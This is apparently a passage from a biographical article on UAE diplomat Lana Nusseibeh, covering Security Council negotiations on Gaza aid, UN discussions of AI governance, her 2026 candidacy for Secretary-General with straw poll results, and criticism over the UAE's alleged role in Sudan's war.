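The UAE wanted the UN to set up its own system in Gaza for monitoring all aid from countries outside the conflict. Several Council members worried that this would add another layer of checks and slow deliveries. The United States proposed that the UN only report on efforts to coordinate monitoring. The UAE refused because this would have removed the resolution's main purpose.

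On 20 December it became clear that the United States would probably veto the text, and the vote, already late, was postponed again. The United States and Egypt, which was not a Council member but controlled the Rafah crossing, then worked out a compromise between themselves. Under it, the Secretary-General would appoint a coordinator to facilitate, monitor and verify aid shipments and set up a UN mechanism to speed them up. The UAE put the compromise wording into its draft.

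#### How to refer to the fighting

After the veto, the UAE stopped asking for a ceasefire and instead wanted the Council to call for a "cessation of hostilities", which diplomats regard as something between a pause and a ceasefire. The draft of 18 December called for an "urgent suspension of hostilities" and "urgent steps" towards a lasting end to them. At American insistence, the final text asked only for efforts to "create the conditions" for a lasting end to hostilities. The United States also had negotiators remove wording that might have imposed binding obligations and references to Israel as "the occupying power".

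Just before the vote on 22 December, Russia proposed restoring the language of 18 December. Ten members, including the UAE, supported the change and four abstained, but the United States vetoed it. The Council then adopted the UAE's text as resolution 2720 with 13 votes in favour, while Russia and the United States abstained. The Council demanded "immediate, safe and unhindered" delivery of aid at scale throughout Gaza, as UN News' *Security Council adopts key resolution on Gaza crisis; Russia, US abstain* (2023) reported.

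At a later UN debate on the American veto of Russia's amendment, Nusseibeh pointed out that the amendment had originally been part of the UAE's draft. She said the veto was one of ten during the UAE's term, the most in any two-year period since 1988 and 1989. The UAE had given up much of the language in its draft to avoid an eleventh veto. It obtained a resolution on aid, but American and Egyptian diplomats worked out the decisive compromise.

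### Counter-terrorism and artificial intelligence

In 2023 Nusseibeh also became chair of the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, according to that year's list of powerful Arabs in Gulf Business, a Dubai magazine. The committee includes all 15 Council members and monitors how states carry out the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions. The chair runs its meetings and represents it in public, but the members decide by consensus. The Council had already recognised in resolution 2129 of 2013, on the work of the committee's expert staff, that terrorists were increasingly using information technology to recruit, raise money, plan attacks and incite others.

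The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Britain convened it as that month's president, and the speakers included Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, spoke for the UAE, according to the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). Nusseibeh was also an assistant minister, but for political affairs.

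Sharaf said AI was developing faster than governments could follow, and urged states to agree on common rules "before it is too late", including ways to stop AI tools from spreading hatred and disinformation. He wanted the technology to help detect terrorist activity and calm conflicts, and warned against reproducing real-world bias, especially against women and people with disabilities. He also opposed "overly rigid rules", which he thought would hold back innovation in emerging economies. He did not propose a particular treaty or institution, whereas Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI.

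On 19 December, while the vote on aid to Gaza was still on hold, the UAE and Albania held an "Arria-formula" meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation. Council members use this informal format to hear from outside experts, not to make decisions. In their concept note, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the two countries' permanent missions presented the meeting as a continuation of the July meeting and resolution 2686. They asked how the Council should assess AI's capacity for disruption, and how UN missions could use AI to counter false information.

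Sharaf and Albania's Hoxha chaired the meeting, and Sharaf again gave the UAE's statement. This time he put more weight on differences between countries. He wanted an international framework that left room for national AI policies without letting the countries that had moved first widen their lead over developing ones. He also called for technology companies and governments to work together on teaching people how to use and guide AI.

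Council members disagreed about whether the Council should address AI at all. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023) recalls that in July Brazil preferred to discuss AI in the General Assembly, while Russia objected to duplicating other UN talks and to any supranational oversight body. Nusseibeh's mission helped bring AI before the Council in December, but Sharaf presented the UAE's position at both meetings.

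## Ministerial posts and the bid to become Secretary-General, 2021 to 2026

Nusseibeh became Assistant Minister for Political Affairs at the foreign ministry in February 2021, before the UAE joined the Security Council. For just over three years, she held the post alongside her job in New York. An assistant minister is a senior official who runs one area of the ministry's work but does not sit in the cabinet.

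### From assistant minister to the cabinet

In December 2021 the president, Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, gave her the rank of Minister, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President issues Federal Decree granting Lana Zaki Nusseibeh rank of Minister* (2021). She kept the same two jobs and did not join the cabinet for almost four more years. The rank probably mattered most for her standing with other governments, since the ministry announced it four days before the Council term began.

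She left New York in April 2024, and Abushahab took over the mission. In Abu Dhabi she kept the political affairs post and also served as an envoy of the foreign minister, according to The National's *Lana Nusseibeh and Saeed Al Hajeri named Ministers of State*. As envoy, she covered the European Union.

The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, named her a Minister of State on 9 September 2025, together with Saeed Al Hajeri, a former assistant minister for economic and trade affairs. Sheikh Mohammed's announcement, published by the Dubai Media Office, gave neither of them a specific portfolio.

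Much of her public work at this time concerned Israel and the Palestinians. In early September 2025 she warned that Israeli annexation in the West Bank would be a "red line" for the UAE. The day before her promotion she told the Hili Forum, a conference in Abu Dhabi, that Hamas's attack and Israel's "horrific war in Gaza" had sharply raised the risk of radicalisation. She still defended the Abraham Accords and said the UAE had always known that extremists would try to overturn them.

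Her European work included the UAE's talks with the EU on a free trade agreement and a broader partnership agreement. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the trade minister, opened the trade negotiations with the European Commission in May 2025, so her part in them was probably more political than technical.

Other officials were mainly responsible for AI. Omar Al Olama has been the UAE's minister of state for artificial intelligence since 2017, and Sharaf handled advanced technology at the foreign ministry. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and chairman of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, was a leading figure in the technology talks with Washington. Neither the biography issued with Nusseibeh's appointment in 2025 nor the official announcement of her nomination in 2026 credits her with an agreement on AI or technology. The announcement lists six fields she has worked in, including peace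 and security, climate risks and women's affairs, but not technology.

### A late nomination

The UAE nominated Nusseibeh for Secretary-General on 21 October 2026. The president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, sent the nomination letter to the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, and praised her experience of the UN and her judgement, according to the Emirates News Agency's *UAE formally nominates Lana Nusseibeh for United Nations Secretary-General* (2026).

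The first candidates had answered questions in public in April, and the Council had held six informal ballots before Nusseibeh joined the contest. In the sixth, on 16 October, at least two permanent members opposed every candidate. Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, withdrew the next day. The deadlock gave a new candidate a chance, and Nusseibeh was well known to the people voting. Diplomats in New York described her as a competent manager and a skilled negotiator, according to *Rights' monitors raise concerns over senior UAE diplomat bid* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If chosen, she would be the first woman to lead the UN and the second Arab, after Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt.

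The Gulf states backed her within a week. Palestine also endorsed her, which helped to answer critics of the UAE's ties with Israel. But as a UN observer, Palestine cannot vote in the Security Council or on the final appointment in the General Assembly.

Nusseibeh took leave from her government post to run for Secretary-General but did not resign. In early December, the website that published the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE withdraws from Quad on Sudan with immediate effect* (2026) still listed her among the ministers.

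### The vision statement

Candidates for Secretary-General publish a vision statement setting out their programme. Nusseibeh's has eight themes, according to *8 محاور في رؤية لانا نسيبة لمستقبل الأمم المتحدة* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Her central idea is that the UN exists to help the world reach agreement, not to agree with it. She gives examples from her own career, such as enemies who agreed to free prisoners and a divided Security Council that agreed on a common position.

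She begins by arguing that governments must make concessions immediately and often alone, while the benefits come later and are shared by everyone. She says cooperation has still produced large gains, including the eradication of smallpox and the recovery of the ozone layer, but governments now trust each other and the UN too little to keep compromising. As evidence, she cites three consecutive review conferences on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that ended without an agreed outcome. She wants to rebuild trust by delivering quicker and more certain results.

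Her second theme is the role of the Secretary-General. The Secretary-General has no army and no vote, so in her view the power of the post lies in bringing others together. Member states set the UN's tasks and budgets, and the Secretary-General can offer them evidence and options but cannot impose a consensus. She cites Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars the Secretary-General from taking instructions from any government, and promises not to make exceptions for friends or hold grudges against critics.

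She favours building peace from small agreements, such as a local truce or a corridor for food and medicine, which give each side some proof that the other keeps its word. She would put prevention first and have the UN judge every peacekeeping mission by how soon it could responsibly leave.

Development is the most detailed theme. Nusseibeh expects no return to the aid model of the past three decades, and wants national priorities to replace scattered programmes led by UN agencies. More than a billion young people in developing countries will enter the job market in the next 15 years, and she considers the UN poorly prepared to help them find work. She also proposes fairer solutions to debt and better data for investors, who she thinks often overestimate the risks of lending to poor countries. She would judge the UN's development work by the results each country can point to rather than by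 how much the UN spent.

The fifth theme presents human rights as common ground for agreement. AI also has a theme of its own in the programme.

In public she has put more weight on wars and the state of the UN than on AI. She answered questions in the General Assembly on 27 October, in the kind of open dialogue that her working group had reviewed in 2017. *UAE's Lana Nusseibeh says she would take political risks to secure peace* (Massoud, 2026) reported her view that the organisation could not go on as before, with less money for development and deeper divisions among its members. In an interview three weeks later, she promised a leaner UN and early action on wars from Ukraine to Gaza (Euronews, *UAE's Lana Nusseibeh pledges 'relentless diplomacy' in bid to lead the UN*, 2026). Neither outlet included AI among the priorities at the top of its report.

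### The AI work that awaits the next Secretary-General

Whoever wins will take over a much larger AI programme than Guterres did in 2017. The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the technology's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to respond to them. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released its preliminary report. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) describes the report's evidence of human rights violations and of growing harm to women and children, and identifies building on the report as a key task for the next Secretary-General.

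At the same meeting, Guterres announced several new schemes, including a pledge on child safety and an initiative on the environmental impact of AI. The most expensive is likely to be a global fund to help poorer countries build AI skills and capacity. The fund was still a proposal in November, so his successor may have to raise the money.

Guterres added one more task five weeks before leaving office. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called on member states to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", UN News reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. He said power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the UN was not adequately equipped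 for the change. He added that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

The talks on autonomous weapons have gone on longer and are more difficult. Guterres has long wanted a binding ban on machines that choose and kill people without human involvement. Governments meeting in Geneva in November agreed to develop international rules over two years but did not open negotiations on a treaty, according to Arete News, a site that covers international organisations.

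None of this gives a Secretary-General power over AI companies or governments. Member states would have to negotiate the framework and any weapons treaty. That fits the limited role Nusseibeh describes in her vision statement, in which the Secretary-General supplies evidence and options and waits for states to be ready.

### The straw polls

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation. The Council first tests support for the candidates in informal secret ballots called straw polls. Each of the 15 members marks a ballot for each candidate with "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed", as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains. Under the Council's usual rule, the recommendation needs nine votes and no veto.

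A "discouraged" vote from a permanent member therefore signals a possible later veto. In some rounds the permanent members use ballots of a different colour, which shows how many of them oppose a candidate but not which ones. The Council does not publish the results, so the totals below come from leaks, mostly through PassBlue.

Nusseibeh first took part in the seventh ballot, on 30 October. The Council had gone back to identical ballots because there was a new candidate. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 votes in favour and four against. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had nine in favour. *A Clear Frontrunner, But No Clear Winner* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that Nusseibeh fell short of "a key threshold", presumably nine votes in favour.

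Massoud (2026), in *Costa Rica's Grynspan extends lead in race*, reported that Grynspan extended her lead in the eighth ballot in early November. Nusseibeh remained in contention. Before the ninth ballot, on 20 November, Goldberg (2026), in *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*, described her, Grynspan and Grossi as the only real contenders among eight candidates.

The Council used coloured ballots again for the ninth round. Nusseibeh received seven votes in favour, and three of the five permanent members opposed her. The American ambassador called on candidates without enough support to "step aside", according to *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026).

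Her position had improved by the tenth ballot, held ten days later on 30 November. Eight members supported her and five opposed her, including one permanent member, according to Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026). Grynspan again had 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of those against came from permanent members. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, also had eight votes in favour, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

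Two permanent members backed Nusseibeh and one opposed her, so the other two must have expressed no opinion. Those were the only "no opinion" votes she received, which means that the ten elected members split six to four in her favour. Permanent members can abstain in a formal vote without blocking a candidate, so she needed one more supporter and needed the permanent member opposing her to change its mind. Grynspan already had enough votes but had to persuade two permanent members to support her or at least abstain.

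In *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing*, Goldberg (2026) saw a two-way race emerging between the two women. The contest was still undecided in early December, and Guterres was due to leave on the 31st.

### The dispute over Sudan

The main objection to Nusseibeh's candidacy concerns the war in Sudan. The Sudanese army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been fighting since April 2023, and the war has driven more than 14 million people from their homes. The RSF has committed mass killings, including in the city of El Fasher. Sudan's government accuses the UAE of arming the group, which the UAE denies.

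In January 2024 the UN Panel of Experts that monitors the arms embargo on Darfur, in western Sudan, reported credible allegations of Emirati support for the RSF, with supplies arriving through Chad. Nusseibeh, then ambassador, called the allegations "categorically untrue", and her mission wrote to the panel that the flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that foreign weapons, fighters and supply networks were helping to sustain the war, and named individuals and entities in the UAE among those involved. These findings make a flat denial hard to accept, but they do not quite prove that the Emirati government arms the RSF. The panel called the allegations credible, not proven, and the involvement of a company in the UAE does not establish the involvement of the state.

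Human Rights Watch has built much of its case against Nusseibeh on those denials. In a statement of 3 December, allAfrica's *UAE Secretary-General Candidate Whitewashes Abuses* (2026), it said she had a long record of undermining UN inquiries. It added two other charges:

- In 2016 and 2018 she insisted that the UAE respected the laws of war in Yemen, while the coalition it belonged to was carrying out unlawful air strikes that killed civilians.
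- In 2025, as a minister of state, she reportedly lobbied European lawmakers before they voted on a resolution about Sudan, which in the end did not mention the UAE.

Other campaigners had organised against her within a week of the nomination. At an online meeting on 27 October, Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, said that she "blatantly denies" the UAE's role in arming the RSF "without regard to the facts". A website called "No to Lana" urged people to write to UN missions, and Reuters reported more than 38,000 emails. Sixty-seven British parliamentarians also objected to her candidacy, though they do not decide how Britain uses its vote or veto in the Council.

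In her defence, ambassadors speak on instructions, and any Emirati ambassador would have had to deny the charge. Her critics reply that a Secretary-General has to stand behind the UN's own investigators, and that she spent years rejecting their findings. Her answers as a candidate have not settled the matter. When Reuters asked how the allegations might affect her bid, she said that she had taken leave from her post and would focus on Sudan's humanitarian crisis. She later promised the UN's full support for efforts to reach a ceasefire. In early November she said the RSF must answer for "atrocities", according to The National's *UN candidate Lana Nusseibeh says Sudan's RSF must answer for 'atrocities'* (2026). That statement put some distance between her and the RSF but did not address who supplied the group.

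On 2 December, two days after the tenth ballot, the UAE left the Quad, the group in which it had worked with the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt to end the war in Sudan. In September 2025 the four had proposed a three-month humanitarian truce, followed by a permanent ceasefire and a nine-month transition to civilian rule. The Emirati foreign ministry said the others had not fully agreed to its priorities, which included an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. It described the UAE's role in Sudan as solely humanitarian and said the country would take no further part in talks on Sudan's future, according to Al-Monitor's *UAE withdraws from Quad grouping set up to end war in Sudan* (2026). Leaving may also have helped Nusseibeh, because Sudan had always objected to the UAE's presence in the process, but the ministry did not give this as a reason.

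Sudan's government welcomed the withdrawal and said it hoped for practical steps to end Emirati "interference", according to Xinhua's *Sudanese gov't welcomes UAE's withdrawal from Quad on Sudan crisis* (2026). But it remained critical of Nusseibeh. On 6 December the justice minister, Abdullah Dirif, called her nomination a moral test for world leaders and asked how someone who had denied the UN's own reports could lead it, according to allAfrica's *Nomination of Lana Nusseibeh for UN Secretary-General Is a Moral Test* (2026). Dirif belongs to one side in the war and has a strong motive to criticise her, but Human Rights Watch has made the same complaint about how she treated the UN reports.
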